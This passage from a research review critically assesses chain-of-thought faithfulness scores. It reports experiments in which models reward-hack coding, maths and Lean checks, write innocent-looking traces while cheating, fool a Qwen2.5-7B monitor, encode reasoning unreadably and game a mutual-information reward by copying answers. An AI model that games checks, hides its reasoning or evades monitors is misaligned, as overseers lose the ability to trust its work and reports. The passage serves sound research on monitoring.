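| Post-hoc | Near zero | No prediction | No prediction |

As training went on, each score fell as expected in the models trained to have the fault it was designed to detect: necessity in the post-hoc models, paraphrasability in the encoded ones and substantivity in the ones with unwritten reasoning. But substantivity should have stayed at its original level in the encoded models, and at the last checkpoint it was slightly above that level on the grid task and still below it on the date task. The paraphrasability signal was clearest early in training and then faded, most visibly on the grid task. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of this happened because they found it hard to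 train encoded and unwritten reasoning without losing accuracy.

### How hard the tests were

The post-hoc test was easy because the answer was still in the prompt after the experimenters removed the trace, so the model only had to copy it. An answer that a model has settled on in its activations is harder to detect, because the model may not be able to state it on demand. These tasks couldn't provide such a case, because Liu and colleagues chose tasks that models mostly fail without a trace. A closer test would use questions that a model has learned to answer directly, although it might still use a trace when it had one.

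The test for unwritten reasoning was close to circular because these models wrote irrelevant reasoning, and the substantivity test replaced it with more irrelevant reasoning under the same instructions. The score would be near zero whether the model worked out the answer in its activations or guessed.

The encoded models were a better test, but their average paraphrasability was only −0.020 to −0.048, depending on the paraphraser and its settings, with standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.059. A score of −0.048 means that rewording increased L by about a tenth, which would lower an answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.89. Perhaps the paraphraser left words like "plankton" in place. The prompt also listed the whole codebook, and a model that learned an encoding in secret wouldn't have one in its prompt. The score could barely detect a known code on average and couldn't reliably detect it in a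 single trace, so a score near zero for an ordinary model is weak evidence that its reasoning isn't encoded.

### A scale that magnifies small changes

The denominators in these formulas cause a further problem. Necessity depends only on the ratio of L_direct to L, not on the size of either value. The probabilities below are invented.

| Probability without the trace | Probability with the trace | Gain in bits | Necessity |
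|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.013 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 4.64 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.99 |

In the first row, the model was almost certain of its answer without the trace, yet the score is far higher than in the second row, where the trace doubled the answer's probability. The ratio has an advantage for long answers, because adding tokens tends to increase both L_direct and L. But the score is least stable when the model is very confident both with and without the trace, as it is likely to be if it settled its answer beforehand. A post-hoc trace could score 0.82 because of a change in confidence that no user would notice. Reporting the gain in bits as well would show how small that change was.

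Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, checked a different necessity score against outside judgments. The score measures how much the answer's probabilities change when the model can't attend to the trace while answering. They gave two models science questions with misleading hints and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The necessity score was lower for Qwen3-8B, even though it acknowledged the hint more often, so Jia and colleagues consider the score unreliable by itself. Scores based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to each token, ranked the two models as expected.

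With only two models to rank, a score has an even chance of getting the order right by luck. The supposed error may also be a correct measurement of contribution, since a trace that openly credits a hint can still contribute little to the answer.

### Rewarding mutual information

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues ran the most extensive training experiments on a contribution score. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward, on three tasks that each had a loophole:

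- In the coding task, a program had to pass two tests that the model could see, so it could cheat by hard-coding their answers. A third, hidden test checked for this.
- In the maths task, the checker accepted the correct answer or any negative number.
- In the Lean task, the model had to translate a mathematical statement into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The reward required only that the result compile, so an empty statement such as "True" would pass.

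They made it easy for the model to discover how to cheat. They trained it on some cheating solutions before the coding runs, and included a hint in the maths prompt that negative answers earned more reward. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, acted as the monitor and judged from the prompt and the trace whether the first model was cheating.

They compared four rewards. The first was for passing the flawed check, and the second added a reward whenever the monitor saw no cheating. The third added the mutual-information estimate described earlier to the second. The fourth instead added a reward for traces that led the monitor to the correct verdict, and computing this reward requires labels. The table shows averages over the last 100 training steps for models with 7 billion parameters.

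| Task | Reward | Mutual-information estimate | Monitor accuracy | Cheating | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Check only | 0.002 | 92% | 96% | 3% |
| Coding | Check and monitor | 0.004 | 28% | 72% | 25% |
| Coding | With mutual information | 0.030 | 89% | 12% | 71% |
| Coding | With labels | 0.016 | 94% | 5% | 79% |
| Maths | Check only | −0.116 | 32% | 99% | 1% |
| Maths | Check and monitor | −0.160 | 6% | 97% | 1% |
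| Maths | With mutual information | 0.069 | 94% | 1% | 19% |
| Maths | With labels | −0.010 | 94% | 1% | 26% |
| Lean | Check only | 0.019 | 16% | 85% | 14% |
| Lean | Check and monitor | 0.023 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Lean | With mutual information | 0.059 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| Lean | With labels | 0.018 | 81% | 6% | 32% |

True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative maths figures show that the estimate is only approximate. The estimate divides each output's score by the output's length, which gives short outputs extra weight and may explain the negative values.

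Traces became less informative even when the reward did not depend on them. Anwar and colleagues report that mutual information and monitor accuracy both fell on maths and Lean when the check was the only reward. The maths model would write honest-looking working with correct intermediate steps, then give an answer that used the loophole. When they repeated the Lean task with Gemma 4 12B, cheating rose from 6% to 83% between the first and last 20 batches. Monitor accuracy fell from 73% to 17% over the same period, and the mutual-information estimate fell from 0.031 to 0.025. Developers who avoid training against a monitor may therefore still end up with traces that mislead one.

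Rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. The paper also reports that mutual information fell further on all three, but the final figures support this only for maths. On coding and Lean, estimated mutual information was slightly higher with the monitor reward than without it.

Adding mutual information to the reward had a much larger effect, cutting cheating from 72% to 12% on coding, from 97% to 1% on maths and from 98% to 26% on Lean. Correct solutions became far more common, though still less common than with labels.

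### What the monitor's accuracy measured

Much of the rise in monitor accuracy came from the fall in cheating. In the coding run that rewarded mutual information, the model cheated 11.9% of the time, so a monitor that always answered "no cheating" would have been right 88.1% of the time, and the actual monitor was right 88.9%. With only the check and monitor rewards, always answering "no cheating" would have been right 28.0% of the time, and the monitor was right 28.5%. On maths and Lean, always answering "no cheating" would have been more accurate than the monitor in the runs with mutual information.

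The reward may still have worked by making traces more honest. If a model's output has to follow from its trace, the model can't easily write an innocent trace and then cheat, and a trace that reveals the cheating loses the monitor's reward. Solving the problem properly earns both rewards. These accuracy figures don't show whether the monitor got better at catching the cheating that remained, which would require separate error rates for cheating and honest outputs. In some coding runs with a 3-billion-parameter model and no monitor reward, adding mutual information generally meant fewer missed cheats but more false alarms.

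The same problem affects the correlation between mutual information and monitor accuracy. Anwar's group tracked both through training and calculated rank correlations over time:

| Task | Check and monitor | With mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Maths | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Lean | −0.10 | −0.42 |

The high correlations under monitor pressure could come from changes in cheating. When a coding model begins to cheat, a monitor that it can fool becomes less accurate. Mutual information may fall at the same time because the prompt largely determines a program that hard-codes two visible tests, which leaves less uncertainty for any trace to remove. Both measures would then fall together without one being a good guide to the other. The correlations in the second column may be lower because both measures stay high for most of the run, which leaves little variation to correlate.

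Lean is the clearest counterexample. The three Lean runs that didn't reward mutual information ended with estimates between 0.018 and 0.023, but their monitor accuracy ranged from 1% to 81%, a difference that a developer watching only the estimate would have missed.

Mutual information also doesn't seem to track how much a model depends on its trace. The correlation was highest on coding, where a trace made little difference. Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 69.4% of the coding problems with a trace and 68.4% without one. A trace helped more on maths, where it raised the chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts from 16% to 34%.

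A separate judge model rated the final traces from 0 to 4 for readability (how easy they were to follow) and completeness (how fully they explained the answer). Readability was above 3.9 in every run it rated, even on Lean, where the monitor was right only 1% of the time. On maths, the model trained with the monitor reward scored 3.27 for completeness and the one trained with mutual information added scored 3.33, although the first nearly always cheated and the second almost never did. A trace can therefore seem clear and complete without showing how the model chose its answer.

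### Raising the score without helping the monitor

When a score is used as a reward, a model may find ways to raise it without reasoning better. In the GPT-OSS-120B test described earlier, 55.1% of traces repeated the answer when the prompt hinted at what the grader rewarded. A judge model labelled only 0.9% of those outputs as deliberate gaming, so looking for stated intent would have missed nearly all of the change.

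The reward also contributed to the repetition. With the other prompt, which explained how to exploit the estimator, 26.0% of traces repeated the answer when the reward included mutual information, compared with 2.0% when the reward was for correct answers alone. Anwar's group ran no such control for the prompt that produced the 55.1% rate. They conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward, because the average score changed little. I would put it less strongly, since the model did adopt the behaviour the prompt suggested, even though it gained little reward from it.

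Copying also appeared without any such prompt. After training with mutual information on Lean, 53% of traces contained the complete final output, compared with none when the model was rewarded for correct translations. Anwar and colleagues explain this as drafting, since the copied text typically began 58% of the way through the trace and the model sometimes revised it. Deleting the copied passages only changed monitor accuracy from 51.2% to 51.6%, so copying didn't account for the monitor's gain in accuracy. But they didn't recalculate mutual information after the deletion. A draft that the model then copies makes the output very predictable, which could explain why the mutual information estimate was so high on Lean while the monitor did poorly.

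When the cap on the mutual-information reward was too high, a 3-billion-parameter model on the coding task often produced degenerate outputs instead of working code.

Another experiment tested whether the mutual-information reward would encourage encoded reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B had to solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044 while making the monitor predict that it would get them wrong. Without the reward, it skipped steps in its trace, and the monitor rejected almost everything it wrote. It still solved nearly 60% of the equations, presumably by doing the missing steps in its activations.

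Five runs added mutual information to the reward. In one, the model stopped fooling the monitor, wrote out its full working and solved nearly every equation. In three, it showed more of the steps but sometimes included mistakes that it didn't carry into its answer. The fifth run used a monitor instructed to accept incomplete traces, so skipping steps no longer worked. That model developed the unreadable, high-scoring traces mentioned earlier.

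Those traces could score highly because the estimate uses the writing model's own probabilities, so a private code scores as well as plain English. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the estimate with another model's probabilities. The reward would then depend on what an outside reader can use, as the steganographic gap does, although they expect this version to be harder to estimate and optimise.

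### Training on the effects of edits

Swaroop and colleagues' method, LIFT, uses the results of interventions to train a model to depend on its trace. It replaces one step with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject, rewritten to match the style of the trace, and has the model continue to a new answer. The step's score is the fall in the original answer's log-probability. LIFT then trains the model on continuations where the replacement had a substantial effect, leaving out the replacement so that the model doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts. It also adds the correct answer to many of these examples to protect accuracy.

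On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 1.33 after this training, compared with 0.58 for a comparison model. Its truncation score, which LIFT doesn't train on directly, was also higher, at 4.66 compared with 3.47. Both measures were higher after training for all three models on all three benchmarks. However, Swaroop's group had fine-tuned the comparison models on 3,000 questions with only the final answers. This may have taught those models to rely less on a trace, which could account for some of the difference.

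The paper reports no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 41% after LIFT and 50% in the comparison model, and the printed margins of error don't overlap. Its accuracy on StrategyQA was higher after LIFT, at 84% compared with 77%.

When Swaroop and colleagues removed the training on correct answers, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K rose to 3.14, while its accuracy fell from 87% to 39%. The score is higher when a bad step misleads the model, so a model that never detects mistakes would score very high.

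One example in the paper is the question of whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic kind of dance music, at a funeral. The prompt includes the information that the music is upbeat and that funerals are sombre. For the comparison model, replacing any step of the trace had no effect on the answer. After LIFT, replacing a step made the correct answer about 20 times less likely on average. The trace contributes more after LIFT, but the model is also easier to mislead on a question it could answer from the prompt. That is an improvement only if the overseer cares more about being able to read how the model reached its answer than about resistance to errors.

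The rises in LIFT's two measures are also not fully independent, because both measures reward answers that change when the trace changes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider set of measures in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled several traces per question and trained three small models to prefer the trace that scored highest on one measure. Four of the measures were based on text edits that Lanham and colleagues introduced. Training on one of these four raised another in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. About 36 would have risen by chance if the training had no effect on other measures.

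Training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model trained to respond to changes in its trace may also respond to harmless changes in wording. Training on the unlearning score transferred more reliably, raising scores based on the text or input in 47 of 55 comparisons. Sun and colleagues claim only that some of these scores rise together, not that any of them is valid.

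Jia, Benton and Easley leave scores out of the reward, so the model has none to game directly. In one version of their method, the model reads the prompt normally, but training doesn't strengthen the direct attention from the answer to the prompt. They report that their interventions made shortcuts and cheating more visible in the trace. However, they partly judge success by their own gradient scores.

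### Scores against labelled traces

Other researchers have built test cases without training a model to have a fault. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits two copies of a model to hold different versions of a fact, such as Berlin in one and London in the other. An explanation that uses Berlin is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen et al. (2026) compared eleven methods for detecting unfaithful traces and found detection harder for more advanced models and for questions that depend on specialised knowledge.

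Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) got the least encouraging results, in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*. They designed tasks where the output reveals which intermediate calculations the model must have done, so they could label 3,066 traces from ten models as faithful or unfaithful. Most existing scores performed close to chance, and they did worse on longer traces. The best score for whole traces had an AUC of 0.70, and a different score was best for single steps, with an AUC of 0.59. Neither worked well in both settings.

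These labels concern faithfulness, so a score could match them poorly and still measure contribution correctly, for example by giving a low value to an accurate post-hoc trace. The results are strong evidence against using such scores to judge faithfulness, although many of the papers that introduced the scores present them that way.

No benchmark of this kind yet settles how well the scores measure contribution in frontier models. The training experiments in this section mostly used models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and the models' faults were either obvious or encouraged by the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B was the one much larger model, and it was used only in the gaming test. A harder test would use a large reasoning model that can answer some questions directly, and intervene on its early activations to establish which answers were already settled. For encoded reasoning, the models that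 Schulz and colleagues trained to calculate inside innocent-looking text would be better test cases than a model that writes "plankton" in place of zero.
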